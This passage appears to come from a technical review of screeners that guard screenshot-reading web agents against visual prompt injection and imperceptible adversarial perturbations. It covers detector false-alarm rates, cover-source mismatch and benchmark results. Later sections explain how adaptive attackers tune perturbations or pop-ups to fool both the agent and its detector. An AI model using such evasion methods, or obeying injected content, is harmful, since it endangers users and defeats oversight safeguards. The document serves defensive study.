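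Differences between image sources affect object recognition programs less than steganalysers, because a sharpened photograph of a dog still shows a dog. A steganalyser has to detect a trace that is usually much fainter than those differences.

### How sharpening can look like an attack

Steganalysers use a nine-pixel filter to suppress a picture's content, leaving a noise residual. If a 224 by 224 picture contains independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 steps, the residual has a standard deviation of 12. An attack with an L2 size of 84 typically changes each colour value by about 0.22 steps. If those changes are also independent of each other, the attack raises the residual's standard deviation only to 12.07.

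Ordinary editing changes the residual far more. One sharpening filter doubles each pixel and subtracts a quarter of each of the four pixels next to it. One denoising filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) used both filters as test cases. The table gives the standard deviation of the residual when the attacker adds the perturbation after the editing.

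| Picture | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 12.00 | 12.07 |
| Sharpened | 32.16 | 32.18 |
| Denoised | 0.75 | 1.50 |

A detector tuned to unedited pictures, with a residual threshold between 12.00 and 12.07, would flag every sharpened picture and pass every denoised one, whether or not anyone had attacked them. But the attack doubles the residual of a denoised picture, so a detector tuned to denoised pictures would easily find it.

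A stronger attack can still be confused with sharpening. An attack that typically changed each number by 5 steps would raise the residual of an unedited picture to 32.3, about the same as sharpening alone does.

This example leaves out the picture's content and the rounding of pixel values, and real detectors measure much more than the strength of the residual. But editing changes those other measurements too. Abecidan and colleagues show that sharpening makes neighbouring residuals tend to differ in sign, while denoising makes them tend to agree. Conversion programs also leave different patterns, even when they use only the simplest steps. In an example that Mallet and colleagues reprint, three programs developed the same noisy raw images this way, and the correlation between two of the resulting JPEG coefficients was almost opposite from one program to another.

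### Which differences matter most

*Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) systematically compared the possible causes of detectors' errors on images from new sources, using detectors based on hand-designed features. Differences in how software had processed the images reduced accuracy the most. Deep networks then performed very well in two public contests with deliberately varied images, which raised hopes that they had solved the problem.

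Two years later, Giboulot, Bas and colleagues tested those hopes in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*. They retrained EfficientNet-b3, an object-recognition network, to find messages hidden by J-UNIWARD. For each source they used 10,000 small grey JPEGs and 10,000 copies with hidden messages, keeping 30% for testing. The table shows results for pictures from one iPad at one light-sensitivity setting, so that only the processing differed. Total error is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and guessing gives 50%.

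| Trained on | Error on default processing | Error on light sharpening | Error on strong denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default processing | 10.2% | 23.0% | 28.6% |
| Light sharpening | 16.9% | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Strong denoising | 44.0% | 45.9% | 0.6% |
| A mix of all the processing types | 13.6% | 21.0% | 1.2% |

The network trained on denoised pictures was almost perfect on them and close to guessing on the others, so a detector's accuracy on its own source is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. The loss of accuracy also varied with the camera and its settings. On a Canon, the worst mismatches raised the error from under 2% to about 50%, whereas on a Nikon with very little noise, no mismatch in processing added more than 21 percentage points.

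The researchers also compared five cameras, using the same processing but a different light-sensitivity setting for each. Training on one camera's pictures and testing on another's raised the error by 1 to 28 points, which reflects the combined effect of the camera and the setting. Changing only the light-sensitivity setting on one camera raised the error by up to 10 points. With the same processing, training on smooth pictures and testing on textured ones, or the reverse, raised it by up to about 12 points. Changing the processing within the textured pictures raised it by up to 32 points.

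Mallet and colleagues converted results from several studies to a common scale and found that JPEG compression did more damage than any other processing step. Later steps generally mattered more than earlier ones, perhaps because each step reshapes the noise left by those before it. The ranking is rough because the studies used different detectors and images, and because the steps can interact.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

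Images from a new source can all score higher or lower than those the detector was trained on, which changes the error rates at the old threshold. With the invented bell curves from the earlier example, a threshold of 1.64 gave a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 64%. If images from a new source all score 1.5 higher, the detection rate rises to 97%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 44%, so 900 clean images set off about 400 false alarms instead of 45. If they all score 1.5 lower, false alarms almost disappear, but the detection rate falls to 13%.

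In both cases, the defender can correct for the change by moving the threshold, given enough clean pictures from the new source. A new source can also make the scores of clean and attacked pictures overlap more, and then no threshold restores the old accuracy.

In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme measured both kinds of damage in one experiment. They compared versions 6b and 7 of libjpeg, the standard software library for reading and writing JPEG files. They trained rich-model detectors on 7,500 pairs of images, each a colour photograph and a copy with a hidden message, and tested them on another 2,500 pairs.

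| Library version in training | Version used to read test pictures | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6b | 6b | 29% | 71% | 29% |
| 6b | 7 | 44% | 87% | 29% |
| 7 | 7 | 31% | 70% | 30% |
| 7 | 6b | 31% | 30% | 50% |

The detector trained with version 6b had the same total error after the switch, although it flagged 50% more clean pictures than before. Its scores had apparently just shifted, so a new threshold would probably have brought the false alarms back down. The detector trained with version 7 did no better than guessing after the opposite switch, because it flagged altered pictures no more often than clean ones.

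Detection suffered mainly because of the version the detector used to read the pictures, which a defender can control; the version that had created them barely mattered. Beneš and colleagues tested only one hiding method and one type of detector, and chose these two versions because earlier work had found the largest differences between them.

In their tests of deep networks, Giboulot and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set after seeing the results. Their error rates near 50% therefore mean that no threshold would have separated the altered pictures from the clean ones. A screener who had to fix a threshold in advance could do no better.

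Mallet and colleagues point out that someone hiding a message can choose cover images from a source that confuses the detector, because the defender will then raise the detection threshold to keep false alarms acceptable.

### Pictures made by AI

AI image generators have no lens or sensor, so the noise in their images differs from the noise in photographs. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* tested a wide range of generators and found that people hiding messages in images could exploit this difference significantly, although defenders could reduce the effect.

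For the master's thesis *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, Pristauz-Telsnigg made about 10,000 pictures with each of four image generators, compressed them as colour JPEGs at three quality levels, and hid messages in them. Publicly available detectors, already trained on photographs, missed many of the altered pictures, and their total error was often close to 50%. Further training on generated pictures improved the detectors considerably, even on pictures from generators left out of the training.

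AI-generated images could also cause false alarms in a detector that screens images for agents. In the MIRAGE attack described earlier, an image generator redraws an advertisement before the attacker adds a perturbation. A detector trained to tell these images from ordinary photographs might learn to recognise the generator's noise and then flag harmless AI-generated advertisements. This is an inference from how the attack works. Adding clean generated images to the training data should reduce the risk.

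### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train one detector on many sources. In the iPad experiment, the mixed training set was no larger than the others, yet the detector's error stayed within 3.4 points of the error of one trained on the right source. Older detectors needed far more pictures for the same approach. But the mix included every type of processing in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would handle an unfamiliar type.

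Training on a wider variety of sources doesn't always help. Mallet and colleagues report that a few well-chosen sources can work better than a huge number collected blindly. *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2023) found no evidence that any existing database was varied enough to eliminate the mismatch between training and test images.

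A defender can instead train a separate detector for each source, identify where a picture came from, and apply the matching detector. *Statistical Correlation as a Forensic Feature to Mitigate the Cover-Source Mismatch* (Mallet, Bas and Cogranne, 2024) identifies the source of a single picture from correlations in its noise. For some devices, this worked better than a detector trained on the true source. But the method requires a detector trained on a source close to the right one, and mistakes in identifying the source add to the detector's own errors. Abecidan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a slight error in the JPEG quality setting considerably reduced accuracy.

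Abecidan's team tried to recreate the unknown source instead. Their method, TADA, requires a few hundred pictures from that source, but they don't have to be labelled by whether they contain hidden messages. TADA applies an adjustable filter to raw photographs and compresses the results with the settings recorded in the target pictures' files. It adjusts the filter until the noise residuals have the same statistics as those of the target pictures. The defender then hides messages in the recreated pictures and trains a detector on them.

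The test used photographs from three Flickr users, each with a different camera and unknown editing habits. A detector trained on the user's own pictures had a total error of 1% to 3%. The table shows the increase in total error over that baseline, in percentage points.

| How the defender chose the training pictures | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compression settings, no other processing | 37 | 30 | 45 |
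| A mix of eight varied sources | 14 | 7 | 36 |
| The closest of the eight sources for each picture | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| The closest of the eight sources for the whole set | 27 | 17 | 48 |
| TADA, with 500 unlabelled pictures | 7–9 | 6–9 | 24–27 |

(The ranges for TADA cover sets in which none, half or all of the pictures contained messages.)

Choosing the closest source for each picture eliminated the mismatch for the Nikon but left large errors for the other two. TADA was more consistent, but a detector with 25 points of extra error is still poor. Relative to the data in each JPEG, the hidden messages were about three times as large as those in the tests of deep networks, so a stronger trace doesn't necessarily overcome mismatch. However, the detectors here were simple linear classifiers, and a deep network might have done better.

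TADA assumes that all the target images were processed the same way, and its simple filter can't imitate resizing. It also relies on hidden messages leaving an image's noise statistics mostly intact. Many adversarial perturbations disturb those statistics more, so a defender using TADA against them might need a set of mostly clean images.

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías try to identify when a detector is unreliable because the images differ too much from its training data. They hide an additional message in every suspect picture, so a clean picture now contains one message and a picture that already had one contains two. One classifier checks the original picture for a message, and another checks whether the new version contains one message or two. If the first finds no message but the second finds two, at least one of them is wrong. Many such contradictions in a person's pictures suggest a strong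 mismatch with the training images, and the method can then leave that person unclassified.

The method's accuracy stayed above 80% even with strong mismatch. But it classifies people rather than single pictures, and it assumes that each person has supplied enough pictures from the same source and that the defender knows the possible hiding methods. A defender might adapt it by attacking a suspect picture a second time, but the second attack may change the picture very differently from the first. An agent also needs a rule for pictures on which the screener gives no verdict. Refusing every unfamiliar picture would block many harmless ones, while accepting them all would let an attacker get through by using an unfamiliar source.

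### What an agent sees

These experiments tested photographs and generated pictures, usually in sets that each came from a single source. Any conclusion about screenshots is therefore an inference, but screenshots seem particularly difficult.

A single shopping page may contain black text on a perfectly uniform background, an AI-generated banner and dozens of sellers' photographs. One seller's phone may have denoised and sharpened a picture before the shop resized and recompressed it. Another seller may have uploaded a screenshot of an old advertisement. The browser then scales some pictures to fit the page and shows others at their original size. Finally, the agent's software may shrink its screenshot of the page.

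Mallet and colleagues count this kind of resizing as a strong cause of mismatch because it blends neighbouring pixels, whereas cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. Shrinking sometimes helps the defender by making different sources more alike, but it may also weaken the trace that the detector needs.

If a detector gives the whole screen a single score, ordinary differences between product pictures could hide an attack. In the earlier example, sharpening one photograph raises its average squared residual by about 500 times as much as attacking it does. Scoring each picture separately partly avoids this problem, but the detector then has fewer pixels and must identify the source from one picture. The TADA paper suggests grouping pictures by their noise patterns before adapting to each group. On a page with 30 pictures from 30 sellers, most groups could be too small for this.

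A defender who controls the browser can remove some of these differences. They can keep the image-reading library, fonts, zoom level and screen scaling constant, and save screenshots without lossy compression. They can also inspect the original image files before the browser resizes them. JPEG files record their compression settings, so the defender can at least choose a detector trained on images with the same settings. Beneš and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the library unchanged could prevent sudden failures after a software update.

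The defender can also get an exact reference for some content by having the browser redraw the page's text and buttons without the site's images. Comparing this version with the screenshot would reveal a perturbation across a plain background, as in the WebInject attack, regardless of how the site's photographs were made. However, an attacker who controls the site could make the background itself an image, and the defender would have no clean copy of it.

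The defender has no such control over what happened to a photograph before it reached the page. In the Flickr tests, matching the compression settings but not the rest of the processing still left 30 to 45 points of extra error. The defender can set the threshold using many ordinary screenshots, but even if the average false-alarm rate is acceptable, the rate may differ greatly between sources. An average of 5% could mean that the screener flags half the clean pictures from a tenth of the sources and none from the others.

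An attacker who supplies a wallpaper or a social media post can choose among cameras, editing programs and image generators, and would look for a source whose pictures get low scores from the detector. The defender has to prepare for all of these sources. Mallet and colleagues compare this contest to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the defender wins by matching the attacker's source. Researchers have so far tested that game only in very restricted settings. A website that processes every upload in the same way would narrow the attacker's choice, though what happened to the picture before upload could still leave traces.

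## How well do current screeners work at a false-alarm rate an agent can tolerate?

Suppose a task takes 50 screenshots, all of them clean, and the agent stops at the first alarm. If each screenshot has an independent 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the screener will stop about 92% of such tasks (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). To stop only 1%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, or one screenshot in 5,000.

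A website that screens uploads has a similar problem. If ten of a million pictures are attacks, a detector that catches 93% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about nine true alarms and 50,000 false ones. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. Its last column assumes that the scores of clean and attacked pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give 93% detection at 5% false alarms.

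| False-alarm rate | Clean 50-screenshot tasks stopped | False alarms in a million pictures | Attacks caught, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 50,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 39% | 10,000 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.02% | 1% | 200 | 3 |

The rate of ten attacks in a million and the independence of the screenshots are both assumptions. Successive screenshots often show the same page. If all 50 screenshots in a task always got the same verdict, a 5% false-alarm rate would stop only 5% of tasks, but the agent would be useless on the sites that set off the alarms. The true share of tasks stopped is probably between 5% and 92%.

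Data on visible attacks show how many alarms can be false in practice. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, collected web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them as possible injections. Three language models then judged these pages and a similar number of others, and agreed on an injection in only 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about a tenth of its alarms were right.

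### Very low false-alarm rates in steganalysis

Steganalysts have known for years that detectors can raise too many false alarms outside the laboratory. Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013), in *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, ran this well-known detection tool on more than 40,000 pictures from the internet. Its false-alarm rate was generally quite high and depended on the sensitivity setting.

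Pevný and Ker (2015), in *Towards dependable steganalysis*, aimed for no more than one false alarm in a million images. They compared detectors by their false-alarm rates at the threshold where each caught half the images with hidden messages. The final test used about 4.1 million clean Flickr photographs and 407,000 with hidden messages. The last column below applies the detectors' false-alarm rates to the 50-screenshot task.

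| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Clean tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training and thresholds | 0.13% | 0.91% | 37% |
| Standard training, thresholds set for few false alarms | 46% | 0.033% | 1.6% |
| Training that also penalises false alarms steeply | 51% | 0.0056% | 0.3% |

An agent could tolerate the last detector, which raised one false alarm in 18,000 pictures and still caught almost half of the altered ones. But the test conditions were easy. The hidden messages were very large, all the photographs were JPEGs with the same quality setting, and detection at standard thresholds had caught nearly every altered picture. Even so, its false-alarm rate was more than 50 times the target.

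Very low false-alarm rates are hard to achieve partly because they depend on a few unusual clean pictures. A single classifier trained with the steep penalty overfitted, and on new pictures it had the highest false-alarm rate of the four Pevný and Ker compared. The same penalty worked best when they combined many classifiers, each using a small random selection of the picture's features.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean images, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% takes about 15,000 clean images without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. Levecque, Klein and colleagues write in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that a rate of one in a billion requires more than 10 billion images. Even a large test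 isn't enough, because the rate can change when the images come from a new source.

Levecque and colleagues therefore calculated the threshold from a statistical test. Opening a JPEG produces fractional pixel values, which software rounds to whole numbers. At the highest quality setting, the rounding errors of clean pictures follow almost the same distribution whatever camera or editing program produced them, and a message hidden in the file changes that distribution. They compared each picture's rounding errors with those of about 100 clean pictures. This kept the false-alarm rate within the chosen limit, even when the limit was below one in 10,000, but only after they discarded smooth areas, where the errors depend on each other. At these low rates, their detector caught far fewer altered pictures than one without this false-alarm control.

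Butora and Bas, in *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis*, applied the same idea to a neural network, which detects more. The network's scores for clean pictures followed a bell curve whose width depended predictably on picture size. This let them calculate a threshold for one false alarm in 10,000, and the actual rate on real clean pictures was close to that.

These guarantees would not help much against adversarial perturbations. Butora and Bas point out that processing a picture before compression barely affects the rounding errors, which is why their method works across sources. An attacker who adds a perturbation and then saves the picture as a JPEG should therefore leave rounding errors much like those of a clean picture. The test that discards smooth areas would also have trouble with screenshots, where those areas are large.

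### Tests on web agents

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested 12 detectors, six for images and six for text, against attacks on web agents. The image set contained 2,022 attacked images and 948 clean ones:

- Imperceptible attacks: 500 screenshots from WebInject, which perturbs the whole page, and 298 perturbed product pictures from VWA-Adv, plus 283 screenshots of pages that contained them.
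- Visible attacks: 941 screenshots with injected pop-ups, forum posts, form fields or messages.
- Clean images: 226 product pictures and 722 screenshots. The screenshots showed 361 pages twice, once as they were and once with the numbered boxes that some agents draw around buttons.

Two of the image detectors asked a model whether the image contained an attack, one using GPT-4o and the other using the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. A third used a version of LLaVA trained further for this job. The CLIP detector used CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier then judged. JailGuard made several altered copies of an image, asked a model to describe each copy, and raised an alarm if the descriptions differed too much. The sixth detector raised an alarm if any of the other five did, and the researchers also tried a majority vote.

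| Detector | Clean pictures flagged | Clean screenshots flagged | VWA-Adv pictures | VWA-Adv screenshots | WebInject screenshots | Visible attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 75–94% |
| LLaVA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA, trained further | 0.4% | 12.1% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 11–58% |
| CLIP | 0.9% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0% | 2.2% | 0–14% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 4–8% |
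| Any of the five | 4.4% | 16.8% | 28.9% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 84–100% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1–6% |

The combined detector was no better than chance at finding perturbations in screenshots. It flagged 12.8% of WebInject screenshots and 12.0% of VWA-Adv ones, but 16.8% of clean ones. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because numbered boxes appeared in half the clean screenshots, none of the WebInject screenshots, and most of the other attacked screenshots. Still, GPT-4o, which caught most visible attacks, flagged none of the 783 perturbed screenshots.

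The combined detector did better on VWA-Adv pictures when it checked them individually, flagging 28.9% of them and 4.4% of clean pictures. This suggests that a screener should inspect each picture separately. But if the errors were independent, a page with ten clean pictures would then cause at least one false alarm 36% of the time.

Even GPT-4o's low false-alarm rate is uncertain, because it is based on two false alarms in 722 screenshots. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 1%. At those rates, false alarms would stop between 2% and 39% of tasks that take 50 screenshots.

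A different threshold would not have made the detectors effective. Liu and colleagues also measured detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates, combining visible and imperceptible attacks. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 0.5% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
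| CLIP | 61% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| LLaVA, trained further | 61% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 14.4% |
| JailGuard | 53% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

The strictest of these settings, 0.5%, would still stop 22% of clean 50-screenshot tasks.

The CLIP and LLaVA detectors had been trained on ordinary photographs and on attacks that did not target web agents, so the researchers retrained the CLIP detector on half the images from one attack at a time and half the clean images, then tested it on the rest. Retraining often improved detection of that attack, but not of others. When retrained on VWA-Adv screenshots, the detector flagged 20% of clean screenshots. When retrained on WebInject, it flagged no clean screenshots but detected unfamiliar attacks poorly.

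Some perturbations affect the text a model writes about an image, which text detectors can then screen. VWA-Adv can make a helper model write a false caption for the agent, and 94 of its 298 captions contained an explicit instruction. The text detectors together caught 40% of those 94, with no false alarms on 226 clean captions. They caught only 8% of the captions without an instruction, such as one that stated a false price.

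False alarms also accumulate within a single page. On forum comments and software issue reports, the combined text detector flagged 2.5% of clean segments. The pages averaged 6.7 segments, so Liu and colleagues estimated that the detector would flag 15.5% of clean pages, again assuming independent errors. At that rate, almost every task that involved reading 50 such pages would trigger at least one false alarm.

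### Newer screeners

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a faster detector on the same benchmark. SnapGuard measures how much edge strength varies across an image and treats unusually low variation as suspicious. It also extracts text from the image and from a copy with bright areas inverted to reveal faint words, then checks that text for instructions to an agent.

| Images | Share that SnapGuard flagged |
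|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 4% |
| Clean screenshots | 14% |
| Imperceptible: VWA-Adv pictures | 75% |
| Imperceptible: VWA-Adv screenshots | 13% |
| Imperceptible: WebInject screenshots | 53% |
| Visible attacks | 70–82% |

These results are much better for WebInject and for separate VWA-Adv pictures, though VWA-Adv screenshots still set off alarms no more often than clean ones. Du and colleagues chose a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, but the rate on clean screenshots was 14%. At that rate, false alarms would stop practically every task that involves 50 independent screenshots.

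It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from detecting perturbations. A faint perturbation can make edges slightly more uniform by adding weak ones to flat areas, but a clean page with few edges also has low variation. The benchmark doesn't pair each attacked screenshot with a clean one of the same page, so SnapGuard may partly be detecting differences between pages. The 75% for VWA-Adv pictures could likewise reflect resizing or other processing during the attack. Testing clean copies put through the same processing would show whether it does.

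Different thresholds also make results hard to compare. A CLIP detector caught 2.2% of WebInject screenshots in WAInjectBench. In SnapGuard's tests, a detector of the same type caught 71%, but it also flagged 30% of clean screenshots. JailGuard flagged 45% of VWA-Adv pictures and 54% of clean pictures.

*BrowseSafe++* pairs every attacked page with a clean copy, but it covers only injections that people or software can read. The researchers trained a small screenshot detector on these pairs. It flagged 6.1% of clean pages, and its overall score implies it caught about 93% of the attacked ones. A related detector that read the page's code caught about 98% and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. If errors were independent, an agent that stopped at every alarm would halt on 96% of clean 50-page tasks with the first detector and 49% with the second. Current screeners therefore raise too many false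 alarms for such an agent, even when the attacks are readable.

Visible attacks can also be hard to detect if they look ordinary. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) added misleading text to the screens of shopping, booking and food-delivery apps. A detector that saw only the screenshot caught 79% to 99.7% of the most blatant injections but only 18% to 21% of the subtler ones. It raised no false alarms. When it could also see the agent's plan, it usually did worse. The study also tested imperceptible perturbations, which steered the agent's choice in only about 3% to 9% of cases, but it reports detection results only for visible text.

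### Detectors for vision-language models

Some newer detectors look for the effect of a perturbation on a vision-language model. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes one for CLIP-like models, which score how well an image matches a written description. Even if a perturbation makes an image convincingly match the wrong label, it may also change the image's scores for many other descriptions.

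The detector scores how well each image matches a fixed set of general descriptions in seven categories. It then measures several properties of the scores, including whether related descriptions have similar scores, how far the scores are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image changes slightly. A small neural network uses these measurements to decide whether someone has attacked the image.

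The experiments used only perturbation attacks, most of them meant to be imperceptible. The detector distinguished attacked images from clean ones well when it was trained on the same attack, and remained useful against attacks outside its training data. It also outperformed detectors that measure how far an image lies from clean ones in the model's internal representation.

The test images came from three standard collections of small pictures, most showing one main object. A shopping page contains dozens of objects and a lot of text, so its scores would probably vary much more even without an attack. The attacks also targeted the same model that the detector used, but a company running a screener may not have access to the agent's model.

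Good overall separation doesn't guarantee a usable detector either. The two bell curves from the first table give an AUROC of about 98.6%, but the detector catches only a third of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.02%.

### Responses short of stopping

An agent can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate if, instead of stopping at every alarm, it runs a second check, asks the user, hides the suspicious picture or avoids risky actions. Suppose a second check clears 98% of the clean screenshots that the first one flags, and suppose only two of a task's 50 screenshots come just before a risky action, such as a payment. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate the first check could have while interrupting no more than 1% of clean tasks.

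| Response | Highest tolerable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Stop at any alarm | 0.02% |
| Stop only if a second check agrees | 1% |
| Ask the user only if there is an alarm just before a risky action | 0.5% |
| Ask only before a risky action, and only if a second check agrees | 25% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the second check's errors are unrelated to the first's, but an oversharpened photograph could trigger a false alarm in both. The second check will also miss some attacks that the first caught. If the first catches 93% and the second confirms 80% of those, the pair catches 74%. The second check must be able to detect perturbations. GPT-4o would be a useful second check for pop-ups, but it would clear almost every perturbed image, since it flagged 3% of the VWA-Adv pictures and none of the perturbed screenshots.

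*VALD* (2026) defends vision-language models against adversarial images in two stages. A fast filter passes most clean images, and the rest go through a slower process that compares the model's answers to several altered versions of each image. The paper acknowledges that the filter may miss more attacks as it passes more images. The slower process can also fail if the model makes the same mistake on every version.

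Screening in two stages also saves time. In the SnapGuard tests, GPT-4o took 14.5 seconds per image and SnapGuard took 1.8. At those speeds, checking 50 screenshots would take about 12 minutes with GPT-4o and 90 seconds with SnapGuard. If SnapGuard flagged 5% of them and GPT-4o checked only those, the total would be about two minutes.

Asking only before risky actions would require the screener to keep a record of earlier alarms, because a picture the agent saw ten steps earlier may already have changed its plan. A false alarm on any screenshot up to that point could then trigger a question, so the tolerable false-alarm rate would fall back towards 0.02%.

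Users may tolerate more false alarms if each one prompts a question instead of stopping the task. At a 0.2% false-alarm rate, an agent that takes 50 screenshots per task would ask an unnecessary question about once every ten tasks. At 5%, it would ask two or three per task. People who keep getting false alarms may start approving everything. They also can't see an imperceptible perturbation in the image, so the agent should show them the action it is about to take. A request to send money to a stranger, for example, would look wrong even if the image looked normal.

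Hiding a suspicious picture interrupts the task less. If a page has 30 clean product pictures and the screener hides 4.4% of them, the agent loses one or two. That may not matter if the user wants the cheapest cable, but it would if they want a chair that matches a photograph. The screener also has to identify which part of the page caused the alarm. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for visible injections, therefore scores whether they locate the injected content as well as whether they raise an alarm.

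A website can act on whole accounts instead of single pictures. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* proposes first looking for suspicious channels with a method that raises few false alarms, then examining their pictures with a method that misses few. A website could similarly hold new uploads from a suspicious account for review. Like the pooled tests described earlier, this does little against a single altered picture from a new account.

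## Can a detector withstand an attacker who knows how it works?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker looks for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the victim model. Researchers have tested detectors this way since at least 2017, and most of the detectors have failed almost completely.

### Ten detectors in 2017

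Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three trained a neural network to recognise attacked images. The others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or inside the classifier, blurred the picture, or randomly switched off parts of the classifier to see whether its answer changed. The test pictures were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and small colour photographs from CIFAR-10.

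Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had suggested, even when the attacker knew nothing about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector had caught 99% of images from simple attacks but caught 81% from the stronger one, and it wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

Two of the detectors used statistical tests that had seemed especially promising. The maximum mean discrepancy test checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. In theory it can detect any difference, but the exact version takes too long to compute, so people use an approximation. The approximation could not tell 100 attacked digits from clean ones, and it failed on photographs even with 10,000 images. The second test measured how typical the classifier's internal activity on an image was for the label it assigned. On photographs, the attacked version scored as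 more typical than the original 80% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial images unless the tests were changed significantly. Later results with steganalysers, which first filter out a picture's content, suggest that such changes can work against an attacker who ignores the detector.

One detector worked on MNIST digits because the pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always exactly zero, and the attacks had changed them. The difference disappeared on photographs, and an attacker could avoid it on digits by leaving the edge pixels unchanged.

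Detectors that used a second neural network at first caught about 98% of the stronger attacks on images of digits. Carlini and Wagner then added the detector's score to their search for a small change that would fool the classifier, so that each step also made the detector less likely to flag the image. This is possible because the detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker who has its weights can compute how each pixel affects its score. The new attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

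An adaptive attack can also fail because the attacker set up the search badly, so a detector that survives one attack may still fail against a better one. The detector that randomly switched off parts of the classifier caught 60% of the first adaptive attacks against it. Carlini and Wagner then designed each image to fool many randomised copies of the classifier at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded.

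Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, addressed a common reason that attacks on detectors fail. An attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector, and progress on one goal can undo progress on the other. Their method works on one goal at a time and avoids steps that would set back the other. It reduced the accuracy of four leading defences to 0%, and their detectors flagged none of the adversarial images.

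### Adaptive attacks in 2026

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests web-agent defences with a benchmark called AdaptiveVPI. Its attacks are visible pop-ups that look like ordinary notices but lead to a harmful page or download. The benchmark shows how much these defences can weaken when an attacker adapts, but it excludes pixel perturbations, so it doesn't show how well a perturbation detector would perform.

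The attacker knew how each defence worked but not its weights, and could try up to ten versions of a page. The tuned attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against 10 defences for agents that see only screenshots and against 11 defences for agents that also read the page's code.

That average is weak evidence about adaptation, because the original pop-ups succeeded 89% to 92% of the time on agents with no defence, and most defences barely lowered that rate. Three defences had lowered it noticeably for at least one type of agent.

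| Defence | What the agent sees | Original pop-ups succeed | Tuned pop-ups succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots | 24% | 78% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and code | 16% | 81% |
| DeAction | Screenshots | 61% | 88% |
| DeAction | Screenshots and code | 70% | 74% |
| Worked examples of safe behaviour | Screenshots | 37% | 70% |

Nearly all the alarms from SnapGuard, the fast screenshot detector described earlier, came from its check for images with little variation. Uniform borders in the screenshots often triggered that check. DeAction checks whether each action the agent proposes fits the user's task. Its performance dropped little when the agent could read the page's code, but with that agent it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

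Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD, on their original attack pages. The retrained detector stopped all of those attacks, but it also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1%. It had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups in general.

Detectors of imperceptible perturbations also do worse against adaptive attackers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far built a detector that uses a model's responses to many descriptions. Its AUROC was 98% to 99.9% against three ordinary attacks on two image datasets, but fell to between 77% and 86% when the attacks took the detector into account.

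If the scores of clean and attacked images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 80% catches about a third of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering that rate to 0.02% per screenshot would stop only 1% of clean 50-screenshot tasks, but the detector would then catch about 1% of attacks.

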